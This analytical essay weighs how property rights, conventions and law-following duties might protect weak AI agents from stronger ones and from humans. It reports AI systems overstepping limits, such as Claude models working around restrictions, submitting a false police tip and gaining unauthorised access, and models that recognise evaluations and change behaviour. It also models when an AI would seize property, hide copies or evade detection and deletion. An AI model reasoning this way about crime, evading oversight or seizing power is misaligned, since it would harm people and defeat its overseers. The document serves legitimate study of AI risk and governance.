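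Humans also have less reason to attack. Because the AI uses only 600 units, peace leaves them with 5,400, which is more than the 5,000 they could expect from a surprise attack. If both sides know all this, peace is stable without any rights.

But humans may not know which kind of AI they face. If they hold back and the AI is expansionist, they get 0 instead of the 1,000 they could have had by fighting. If they hold back and it is satiable, they get only 400 more than by fighting. They therefore need to be at least 71% sure that the AI is satiable for peace to have the higher expected payoff. This uncertainty may be the best reason for a satiable AI to want private law rights. If trade gives expansionist AIs a reason to stay peaceful too, humans no longer have to tell the two kinds apart.

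A bare right not to be deleted also works better for this AI than for the one in the original game. This AI has no reason to turn on humans who treat it kindly, and humans give up little by keeping their promise not to delete it.

Trade does less to restrain a satiable AI, however, because at 3 units a trade it has everything it needs after 200 trades. An expansionist AI that expects 10,000 units from trade will tolerate an 83% chance of attack, but a satiable AI won't tolerate more than 50%, however long trade might last, because it doesn't value anything beyond 600 units.

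Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could, even if AIs surpass them at every task, because of *comparative advantage*. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she still gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible might likewise hire humans to maintain its servers, because steering repair robots would use computing time it could spend on primes. It could give the humans vaccine formulas in exchange.

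For this to work, the AI must be short of something that humans don't need much of. If it is short of chips, it can save them by hiring humans. But humans need energy to live, so an AI that is short of energy does better to take over the power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this.

The AI must also have a valuable use for every additional chip. The prime-hunting AI always has one, because there are infinitely many primes. An AI that wanted only the first million primes could, once it had found them, use its idle chips to run the repair robots itself. It might keep buying electricity and spare parts, but it would have no reason to hire people on the scale that Salib and Goldstein imagine.

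This can also be dangerous for the AI, because humans lose little by attacking a trading partner that has stopped trading. In the game with trade, the human reward for peace consists only of the profits from trading. After 200 trades, humans have earned 600, far less than the 5,000 they would get from an attack. The AI would have to make 1,667 trades to be worth sparing, and 1,467 of them would bring it nothing it wants and would amount to tribute in the form of labor. Whether the AI has to provide this tribute depends on why humans might attack. If they only want the resources it uses, 600 units is hardly worth a fight. If they want its work, which is what an AI company sells, then once the AI stops working, its hardware is worth more to them without it.

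### When the threat is another AI

Salib and Goldstein treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another. They defend this by arguing that many copies of one system, with identical goals, may act as a single decision-maker, and that the first highly capable AI may discourage investment in others. They may be right, but treating all AIs as one player leaves out the case where a satiable AI would most need protection, when a stronger AI wants what it has.

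Private law rights would still apply between AIs. A robbed AI could sue the thief, and police could treat a raid on its servers like a raid on a company's. How much these rights protect an AI depends on how well courts can deter AI attackers. In the earlier example, an agent that needs 10 units had no reason to seize anything when an enforcer deterred 95% of attacks. If half of the attacks come from AIs, and courts deter 95% of the human attacks but only half of the AI ones, the unarmed agent keeps its holdings 72.5% of the time and does best to seize 6 units, with the other assumptions unchanged.

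Courts may well find AIs harder to deter. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarizes Claudio Zucca's argument that AI entities with limited liability are almost free to create, so an owner can divide risky activities among many of them and give each very little money. A victim who wins in court then finds nothing to collect. Many entities may also run on the same model, so one defect can make all of them cause harm at once. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy themselves freely, but this would help with the problem of underfunded entities only if the law also stopped human owners from creating them.

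Salib and Goldstein concede that rights make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity with few resources and almost no risk. Human courts couldn't protect a weaker AI from it.

### Whether AIs would keep to the rules

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett argues that the alternative to rights is a permanent arms race, in which humans keep trying to monitor AIs and AIs that fear deletion keep getting better at hiding their goals. He considers an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it can own property, he argues, it will do better by buying and making paperclips openly than by committing fraud and risking deactivation. He also thinks rights would do little harm if AIs turned out to share human goals, since those AIs could give away what they earned. He doesn't want to abandon control altogether, and thinks rights and control can complement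 each other.

A critic in the comments replies that an AI will look for ways to cheat whatever the legal limits are. It may scheme to get property if it can't own any, or to get more if it can. The critic imagines an AI that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught.

If a crime has a 60% chance of doubling an AI's wealth and otherwise costs it everything, an expansionist whose goal is proportional to its wealth would commit it, because the expected result is 1.2 times what it has now. A satiable AI that already has all it needs wouldn't, because it would risk losing what it has for wealth it doesn't need. But a satiable AI with only half of what it needs would, because a 60% chance of having all of it is better than a certain half. The crime stops being attractive once the AI has more than 60% of what it needs. Courts that only protect an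 AI's existing property may therefore not be enough to deter a poor satiable AI from crime, though Shulman's proposal to build AIs whose demands take few resources would help.

Barnett replies to the critic that people mostly refrain from cheating because institutions make it fail. Many students used ChatGPT for schoolwork once they found that they could get away with it, and he expects schools to respond, perhaps with supervised work. The critic thinks this underrates how much people care about their neighbors' approval. Perhaps 1% of humans are indifferent to social norms, whereas nearly all AIs might be, and a society like that couldn't assume that its police and judges were honest.

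The example of the students supports the critic as much as Barnett, because it shows that institutions adapt only after the cheating has spread, which would be too late for pandemics. Human courts do have the advantage of human staff here, but they would lose it if AIs took over enforcement.

### Rights and the off switch

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian that giving AIs rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", according to *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights*. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, call personhood for today's leading AI systems unjustified and potentially disastrous. They argue in part that these systems are probably not conscious. That objection doesn't apply to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which doesn't require an AI to be conscious, just as a company doesn't have to be. But Hoel and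 Aguirre also oppose giving AIs the legal status of companies, and want natural persons to keep control.

This disagreement depends on whether humans can stay in control without granting AIs rights. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights aren't needed for AIs weak enough to control. They think a stronger AI would almost certainly attack if it had no rights, so granting them could at worst postpone the conflict. They accept that a delay could make the conflict deadlier if the AI used its earnings to become strong enough to win with almost no risk. Anyone who thinks humans could stay in control for a long time without granting rights has much less reason to take that chance.

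In reply to Bengio's objection, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that even if the law recognized some AIs as natural persons, it could still require an off switch, because courts already balance one party's rights against another's safety. Permanent deletion might be hard to justify, but in almost every dangerous situation the law would permit a reversible suspension that preserves the AI's weights and current state.

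A satiable AI could accept being suspended until a court restores it more easily than an expansionist AI could. If someone suspends a chess robot after six of the ten wins it wants, it can win the other four later, but a robot that wants as many wins as possible never gets back the games it would have played in the meantime. Both have to trust the court to switch them back on, because neither can act while suspended.

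## Property rights as a convention among AIs and humans

Human courts can't protect anyone from an AI that could defeat humanity. Some writers think property could still be secure without an enforcer strong enough to overpower everyone else. They expect owners to leave each other alone because each fears the precedent a robbery would set.

### Choosing a country to retire in

In the Overcoming Bias blog post *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson asks readers to imagine having to choose a new country to live in. They would want one that valued their skills, sold good products cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. They would care much less about how its residents answered survey questions about their values. Retirees might not mind whether anyone there wanted their skills, but they would still want to be safe from theft.

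Hanson thinks people should choose their future robots in the same way. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be productive, law-abiding partners. Later, humans will be like retirees, with little to sell and only their savings to live on. Hanson thinks they could still live comfortably if the robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves. A robot that robbed a human would then be damaging a law that robots also need.

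In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), Hanson concludes from this condition that humans and robots should live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both, and that their institutions should treat them as similarly as possible. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he puts most of his hope in contracts for retirement and inheritance. If courts enforce these contracts consistently, later generations should hesitate to break them, for fear that other contracts would break down too.

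Hanson doesn't say who would enforce the law against robots that no human could stop. In *A Positive Account of Rights* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the economist David Friedman describes how property can exist without an enforcer. An animal that has marked a territory will fight harder the farther an intruder advances. A fight to the death would be a loss even for the winner, so the intruder usually retreats. In medieval Iceland, courts gave judgments but no government enforced them, so the winner of a case had to do it himself, with help from his kin and allies.

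Friedman thinks modern property works in much the same way. The police may protect an owner, but something must make the police do so, and something must enforce that in turn. He ends the regress with a focal point, a shared understanding of what each person owns and will make large sacrifices to defend. Britain, for example, made very large sacrifices to keep the sparsely inhabited Falkland Islands because giving them up would have put more valuable territories at risk.

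Property of this kind doesn't replace self-defense, because it depends on owners being able to leave an attacker worse off. Friedman also makes an exception for fights in which one side is much stronger. His account therefore fits AIs of similar strength better than it fits humans or weak AIs.

### Why the other states don't seize Alaska

Guive Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, extends the argument in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) to owners who couldn't put up a serious fight. He starts with Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain partly out of goodwill toward Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next.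 People would stop working and investing, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy with it.

Assadi describes secure property as a focal point that one large, visible seizure could destroy. It doesn't require owners to like each other, be equally strong or trade, so humans could live entirely off their investments. The peace that Salib and Goldstein describe, by contrast, lasts only while AIs want to buy human labor.

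He also denies that respect for property depends on a human instinct that AIs would lack. Hunter-gatherers generally have little private property, and some groups have killed skilled hunters who refused to share their meat. Like Matthew Barnett, he thinks even an AI that wants only paperclips would do better to buy them than to revolt, as long as it can't defeat all the other AIs alone.

Assadi cites Russia as evidence of what expropriation does to an economy. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The world war and the civil war caused some of this damage. The Bolsheviks also took property from producers, whereas taking it from humans who no longer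 produce anything would reduce output only if it frightened those who still do.

Filan similarly objects that AIs could rob the useless owners and spare the useful ones, who would then have nothing to fear. Assadi replies by dividing AIs into three grades of increasing capability, A, B and C, with the A AIs only a little more capable than humans. An A AI may be useful today, but it can expect better models to make it obsolete, and by then it will have savings. If the other AIs have learned that they may rob owners who produce nothing, they will rob it too.

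C AIs might feel safe but still need weaker AIs, which could respond to a seizure of property with what Assadi calls a "general strike" or by demanding higher wages. Filan points out that the strongest AIs could kill the strikers and run copies of themselves on the strikers' computers, while human conquerors can't do anything like this with land. Assadi suggests that weak AIs could destroy their own hardware first, since computers are easier to ruin than land, but Filan expects owners to guard computers better as they become more valuable. Assadi adds that the economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive work, so anyone who killed the current ones would have to build more. Even if that need preserved small models as a type, it wouldn't protect the property of the ones that exist now.

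The deterrent also depends on how much there is to take. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of eventually losing everything if the convention holds. The AIs can seize all human property and divide it in proportion to what they already own, but the precedent raises each AI's chance of later losing everything. If we ignore the costs of fighting and lost production, and assume that an expansionist AI achieves its goal in proportion to its wealth, we can calculate how much risk each kind of AI would accept.

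| Share of property that humans own | Seizure multiplies an AI's holdings by | Highest risk of later ruin an expansionist AI would accept | Highest risk a satiable AI with enough would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 90.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 2 | 52.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 14.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.01 | 6% | 5% |

Fear of setting a precedent by seizing human property hardly restrains expansionist AIs while humans own nearly everything, but it could restrain them once humans own little. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property whatever humans do, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. If so, the danger is greatest when AIs are strong enough to seize human property but haven't yet earned much of their own. A satiable AI that has enough gains nothing from a seizure at any stage, so it would refuse to take part if the precedent put it at even slightly more risk.

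### One AI that outgrows the rest

Assadi's argument fails if AIs can switch to a convention that suits them better. He considers three that would exclude humans by limiting ownership to a single superintelligent AI, to AIs with superhuman skill at coordinating, or to AIs in general.

The property argument needs AI progress to be gradual enough that many AIs of different strengths acquire savings inside the human legal system. A single AI that quickly outgrew everyone else could do everything it needed by itself, so it would not need other people's confidence, and nobody would be left to lose confidence after its robberies. Assadi thinks gradual progress is likely because AI abilities are uneven. For example, he says models solve programming contest problems better than almost any professional but struggle to book a flight. He therefore expects AIs and humans to need each other for a long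 time.

The main threat to this forecast is a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AIs improve AI software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AIs do all the research and their output rises in step with software efficiency, then at r = 2 each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and progress slows.

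Estimates of r are very noisy. In fields with good measurements, such as soybean yields, r is usually below 1, though estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. Assadi thinks r in recent AI research has about an even chance of being above 1. But that research had a growing supply of chips and data. In an explosion, there would be no time to build many new chips, and AIs would have to generate all their own data. An AI can discover new facts about chess by computation alone, but not about geography. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10%.

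Assadi last revised his essay in January 2026. In November, the research organization METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

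These figures don't measure r in the situation Assadi has in mind, because Anthropic wasn't working with a fixed supply of chips and data. AI could also double the pace of research for a while with r below 1. However, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, which makes it harder to assume that a shortage of chips would stop it. Assadi's estimate now looks low, although the new evidence doesn't support a particular replacement.

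Rapid progress could also undermine the convention without an explosion. Filan describes Assadi's future as one in which AIs work alongside humans for a few decades before taking over the economy. If they take over within a few years, most of them may have little property to lose when the strongest become able to seize everything. In the interview, Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the risk that he thinks property rights can't remove comes from the possibility that a single AI rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy.

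### Hens, mice and treaty bots

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this kind of argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a single AI may well dominate, but they see no reason for property law to cover humans even if many AIs share the world and need such law. People who see a farmer take a hen's eggs don't consider the farmer a thief, and AIs could likewise take human property while still respecting each other's.

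Assadi doubts that AIs would side with one another against humans. Most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and he thinks mixed coalitions of humans and AIs are at least as likely to form. He makes an exception for AIs that humans have enslaved, since slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing. In 1804, for example, Haiti's first ruler after its revolution ordered the killing of the French who remained there. He sees this risk as another reason to grant AIs rights early.

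Whether robbing humans sets a precedent depends on what other AIs conclude from it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds instead of guessing. Even an imperfect inspection could make other AIs much less afraid that an AI that robbed humans would rob them too. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbor would rob other AIs. It expects every AI that would rob other AIs to rob humans as well, along with half of those that wouldn't. If it sees the neighbor rob humans, the chance rises to 18%. If the neighbor then passes an inspection that gives the right answer 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%.

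Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if inspection proves too difficult, AIs could redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. Two AIs could also oversee the construction of a third that both trust to represent their joint interests. Humans couldn't safely join such a deal, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans, but not perfectly. He points out that even fully rational parties can fail to reach a bargain because they can't reveal what they know without losing an advantage, or because they can't bind their future selves. He thinks exchanging source code wouldn't solve this, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He is most intrigued by the *treaty bot*, an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. But one party could secretly build in a back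 door, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect the design. As long as AIs must predict each other's behavior partly from past conduct, robbing humans will damage an AI's reputation.

Back doors make treaties among AIs harder, but they would be a worse problem for humans, who are the least able to find them. Assadi's reply therefore gives strong AIs a reason to be wary of each other, but it does not show that humans could take part in their agreements.

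He argues that weaker parties don't need to understand the most advanced arrangements to be safe. A man selling ice cream on a beach couldn't follow Amazon's corporate structure or software, but Amazon doesn't rob him. This example doesn't test the idea of property without an enforcer, because the police and courts would stop Amazon if it tried. The Alaska example is better, since the other 49 states could change the law themselves. But Alaskans are much more like other Americans than humans are like a superintelligence, so seizing Alaskans' property would be a far clearer warning to everyone else than seizing humans' property would be.

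Humans' treatment of animals looks like a closer comparison. Assadi, borrowing an argument from Katja Grace, says we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't communicate with them. If we could, we might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Filan objects that many animals understand something like "don't kill me" and people kill them anyway, without worrying that more capable beings might later treat humans the same way. Assadi answers that animals don't respect such a rule themselves, and that most people have never considered what AIs might learn from their conduct, whereas AIs will know that stronger successors are coming. Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they have thought about powerful successors. Assadi says that perhaps he should become vegetarian again because of this argument.

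Yudkowsky and Soares also compare a future full of human property to a city that legally belongs to mice. The mice own most of the property and make the big decisions by running over a board marked with options, and the law requires the human residents to obey. Nobody could predict when or how this arrangement would end, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the humans to end up with almost all the real power.

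The comparison is persuasive for a world where weak owners hold most of the wealth, and the table above gives a similar result. Assadi doesn't expect that world to last, since he thinks AIs will eventually earn most property. But mice that owned only 1% of the city wouldn't be safe merely because they owned less. The humans would have a reason to leave that 1% alone only if robbing mice made them more likely to rob each other.

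### Which side a weak satiable AI is on

A convention that protected all AIs and excluded all humans would protect a weak satiable AI. But stronger AIs could adopt a convention that excludes it too, since several of the reasons for excluding humans also apply to a weak satiable AI.

Mind inspection might work in only one direction. A stronger AI could inspect a weaker one and confirm that it wants very little, which would remove any reason to attack it out of fear. But the inspection could also show that the weaker AI can't retaliate. The weaker AI might understand too little of the stronger mind to learn anything useful from inspecting it, and it couldn't tell whether a proposed treaty bot had a back door. Humans would be in much the same position in such negotiations.

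A satiable AI would also have little economic leverage. Assadi's weaker AIs can threaten to strike because others want their labor, but a satiable AI that has earned all it needs may have stopped working and so have no labor to withhold. It would then already be in the position that an A AI fears, holding property that stronger agents could use while producing nothing for them. This gives it an especially strong reason to defend the rule that idle owners keep what they have, an interest it shares with humans.

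Other owners might defend humans' property for reasons other than precedent. *Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006) models a world without law in which any coalition can always rob a less powerful one without losing anything. Suppose power equals wealth, and a strong AI holds 50 units, a weak AI 25 and humans 25. The strong AI could rob the humans if the weak AI stood aside, but it would then hold 75 units and could rob the weak AI too. A weak AI that foresees this will side with the humans, and with 50 units on each side, the attack can't succeed.

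This protection depends on how much the victim owns. Suppose instead that the strong AI holds 40 units, three middling AIs hold 19 each and a satiable AI holds the 3 it needs. After robbing the satiable AI, the strong one would have 43 units against the others' 57. The others would still be safe together, so they wouldn't need to intervene. With the strong AI still at 40 units and the total still at 100, the satiable AI would have to hold more than 10 before its loss endangered the rest. In this model, allies defend only property large enough to affect the balance of power, so an agent can have a reason to accumulate.

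Stronger AIs could also take the property of an agent with limited goals without openly breaking the convention. A commenter on Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* imagines AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal, or wiping out humans' savings through hyperinflation. Such measures would alarm working AIs much less than a robbery would, because the harm would fall mainly on others.

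A tax on owners who do no work would affect retired humans and satiable AIs in the same way. An AI that needs 2 units a year and earns 4% on its capital can live indefinitely on 50 units. If the others impose a yearly tax of 3% on idle capital, 50 units will last about 29 years, and the AI would need 200 to live indefinitely. Even an AI that never expects to be robbed therefore has a reason to save four times as much, or to keep working after it has enough, in case the rules change.

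If others know that an agent needs little, they can use this to justify taking the rest of its property. In the interview, Assadi describes Thomas Jefferson's plan for Native Americans, which preceded the Cherokee removal. If they adopted modern farming, they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could take the rest in a partly coerced sale. Assadi considers the plan economically rational, though he doesn't call it just. A satiable AI might accept a similar offer if other agents judged its needs correctly, but it would lose any reserve it kept in case they were wrong.

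An AI might take property by persuasion instead of force. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Wei Dai (2012) asks what secure property would mean if a smarter AI could change an owner's goals with a convincing but false argument, or subvert one of the owner's robot servants without the servant noticing. He also thinks attackers have the advantage over defenders in every field of security except cryptography. A weak AI might be persuaded to sign away its property, and other owners would see only an ordinary gift or sale.

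Even open robbery may be hard to prevent. Filan worries that each AI might have a small chance, say 0.5%, of robbing humans. If 100 AIs act independently, the chance that at least one robs humans is about 39%, and after the first robbery the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi suggests that AIs might police each other to protect the system of property rights. To do that, they would have to notice a theft, agree that it was theft, and act before others copied it.

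## Legal duties on aggressive AI agents, and how breaches are detected

An agent can be safe without rights if the law restrains everyone who might attack it. Animals can't own property or sue, but the law gives them some protection by imposing duties on humans, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI*. Similar duties on strong AI agents could protect a weak satiable one, even if it never receives the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. This works only if the strong agents obey, or if someone can catch the ones that don't.

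### Protection through the owner

Current law restrains outsiders from taking an AI agent's resources, though not for the agent's sake. A thief who breaks into a data center and diverts an agent's computing time wrongs the company that owns the machines, and the company can sue or call the police. The agent benefits because the resources it uses are the company's property.

The agent has no such protection against the owner, and little against anyone willing to pay the owner. Suppose an agent uses 10 units of computing time and its work earns the owner 12. A rival could buy those units for 13 instead of stealing them. A satiable agent that has finished its task and stopped working earns the owner nothing, so the owner would accept almost any offer.

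There is another gap when the attacker is an AI. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the legal system always directs its commands at human beings, even when it regulates companies. Much like an animal, an AI agent can currently do damage but can't break the law. The victim has to find a person or company behind the attack and show that they are legally responsible for it.

### State laws against AI personhood

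Several US states have passed laws to stop AI systems from becoming legal persons. Idaho's was the first, and it took effect on July 1, 2022. It denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) recounts that the bill's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists the statute among the AI laws in force.

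North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. In June, The Regulatory Review listed others as pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states that have considered such bills and lists Tennessee as having passed one, which conflicts with The Regulatory Review's list.

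One motive for the state bans on AI personhood is the fear that companies could use it to escape responsibility for what their systems do, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. AI agents had no rights for the bans to remove, but the bans prevent them from gaining private law rights in those states unless the legislatures repeal the bans.

It is less clear whether the bans also stop a state from imposing duties on an AI. *Utah HB 249* forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood in AI, and it defines personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person. Read literally, that definition doesn't cover a status with obligations but no rights, though a defense lawyer could argue that a court imposing obligations was recognizing half of personhood. Idaho's section doesn't define personhood. The question may soon matter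 in practice. *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste 2026) reports that some legal scholars think it may become necessary to take legal action against the AI itself as well as the company that made it.

### Agents built to obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose this status of duties without rights. An AI agent would be loyal to the person it works for but would refuse illegal orders. It would have to obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), though not every minor rule, and it could take some legal risks where the law is unclear. They think the case is strongest for AI systems that exercise government power and are unsure where else the requirement is justified. A satiable agent would want the requirement to apply much more widely, because the agents that might rob it could belong to anyone.

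The alternative is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an *AI henchman*, which breaks the law for its principal whenever it expects to get away with it. A henchman can look law-abiding most of the time. *Law-Following AI* compares it to a drug smuggler who obeys every traffic law because being stopped for speeding could lead to a search. By default there may be a market for such agents, since some customers would pay for one that doesn't refuse to break the law.

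Older proposals for law-abiding machines had programmers translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes and court decisions, look up changes and reason about how they apply. Developers would instead train agents to have "a strong motivation to obey the law" in general. Anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes setting would first have to show that it follows the law. If the agent then broke the law, damages and fines would follow. Technical barriers could also keep agents that would break the law for their principals from running on large computing facilities.

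Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds it quite practical to place legal duties on AI agents. Spanish investment funds aren't legal persons, but they have tax numbers and separate assets, and a court can fine them in their own name. British admiralty courts can treat a ship as the defendant. An AI agent could similarly have a reserved computing budget from which to pay fines.

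The technical half looks much weaker. Hernandez Delgado cites experiments in which models recognized that they were being evaluated and changed their behavior to pass. Such a model could pass every test before deployment and break the law once oversight weakened. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents won't follow the law by default, but Hernandez Delgado objects that they give no technical reason to think obedience to law is easier to instill than good values.

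The duties would also bind the satiable agent. If it reliably follows the law, it won't hide backups from its owner or seize machines to defend itself, even if it sees an attack coming. Its builders have deliberately ruled out these defenses, so its safety depends on whether other builders also made their agents reliably follow the law.

### Vague laws and changed laws

Hernandez Delgado also raises a dilemma about whether agents should obey the letter or the spirit of the law. An agent that follows the letter will look for the closest permitted alternative to a forbidden strategy. For example, it might leave a weaker agent's servers alone but buy up the local electricity supply until the weaker agent can't afford to run. An agent that follows the spirit has to judge what each rule is for, which brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

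Laws written for humans may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that large numbers of agents could learn to get around the rules against market manipulation. Many laws also depend on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to an AI. These problems seem more serious for slow ways of taking property, which a clever agent could keep within the law, than for outright robbery such as a raid on somebody's servers, which is illegal on almost any reading.

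A harder objection is that whoever holds power can change the law. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate standard for AI than values chosen by developers, because it comes from a democratic process. Hernandez Delgado replies that this is only partly true, since laws can lag behind society and reflect the biases of dominant groups. An agent that cannot vote has even less reason to trust the law.

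Obedience to the law might have protected the Cherokee only in part. If Georgia's officials had been law-following in this sense, they would have had to obey the Supreme Court's 1832 ruling. But the removal rested on a treaty that the Senate had approved, so law-following soldiers might well have carried it out too. An agent that relies on other agents to obey the law is therefore safer from robbery than from a legislature that authorizes taking its hardware.

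### Connecting an action to an agent

To punish a breach, an enforcer must know which agent committed it and who is responsible for that agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) describes three tools for this. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to an existing legal identity, such as a person or a company. Certification gives assurance about how a particular running copy of an agent behaves, and an agent ID holds information about that copy. The link to a legal identity doesn't have to be public. This matters to a weak agent because a public register that helps victims find attackers would also help attackers find the weak agent.

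*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends "traceable identity", under which agents carry credentials that cover only specified actions, expire after a set time and can't be transferred between agents. Whoever deploys an agent would have to renew its credentials when the underlying model changes. *SARC* (2026), a design for systems in which several agents work together, requires every log entry to record who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, what tool it used and on whose authority it acted. A summary such as "the agent decided" isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether anyone delegated the decision.

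These records help only people who can see them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an incident in which the AI company Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI had separately noticed strange activity in an evaluation it was running. Hugging Face could not tell from the traffic whom to contact, so no one established that the evaluation had produced the attack until the two investigations connected. Human attackers are hard to trace for the same reason, but agents can act much faster and on many systems at once, sometimes without any human intending harm.

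Credentials work best when an agent's operators want to cooperate. A service can turn away an agent without credentials, but an agent that breaks in through a software flaw bypasses that check.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, gives an example of detection in practice. It describes cases in which the company's model Claude acted on real websites in unintended ways, such as submitting forms or getting around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

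On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). It left the name and contact fields blank (Prokerala, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). The tip went to spam and never reached the police.

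The police learned of the tip on October 7, when Anthropic notified them, according to CBS News. That was 81 days after the tip was submitted, and the police publicly complained about the delay. Once notified, they could find the tip in the site's records. The spam filter had prevented harm, but it couldn't identify the sender as an AI or show whose AI it was, and only Anthropic could easily make that connection.

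A developer's own search can miss incidents too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth, dating from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

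Four incidents are too few to estimate a detection rate, and nobody can count the cases that every search missed. But conditions favored detection here, because the developer had the transcripts and was willing to publish what it found. If somebody else's AI robbed a weak agent, the agent would depend on a search by whoever holds that AI's transcripts, and that party would have a reason not to look.

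### What a penalty costs an AI

In the usual economic account of deterrence, a crime is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose an expansionist agent can steal 10 units from a satiable one. To deter it, a fine has to exceed 20 units if its chance of getting caught is 50%, 50 units if the chance is 20%, and 1,000 units if the chance is 1%. An agent that owns nothing can't pay any of these fines. If it has a reserved budget of 30 units, a fine it can pay will deter it only if it expects to get caught more than a third of the time.

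The obvious alternative is deletion. Let V be the value the agent places on its continued existence, G the gain from the theft, p the chance that someone catches and deletes it, and q the chance that its owner will delete it anyway. The threat deters the agent only if:

p(1 − q)V > G

The factor (1 − q) is there because an agent loses nothing by being deleted if it was about to disappear anyway. If the agent has hidden copies that would pursue the same goal, the enforcer also has to find all of them. The table uses V = 100 and G = 10, and assumes that the stolen units further the agent's goal even if the agent doesn't survive.

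| The thief's situation | Expected cost of a 20% chance of getting caught | Chance of getting caught that would deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Expects to keep running | 20 | Above 10% |
| Expects deletion anyway with 50% probability | 10 | Above 20% |
| Expects deletion anyway with 95% probability | 1 | None is high enough |
| Has three hidden copies, each with a 50% chance of discovery | 2.5 | Above 80% |
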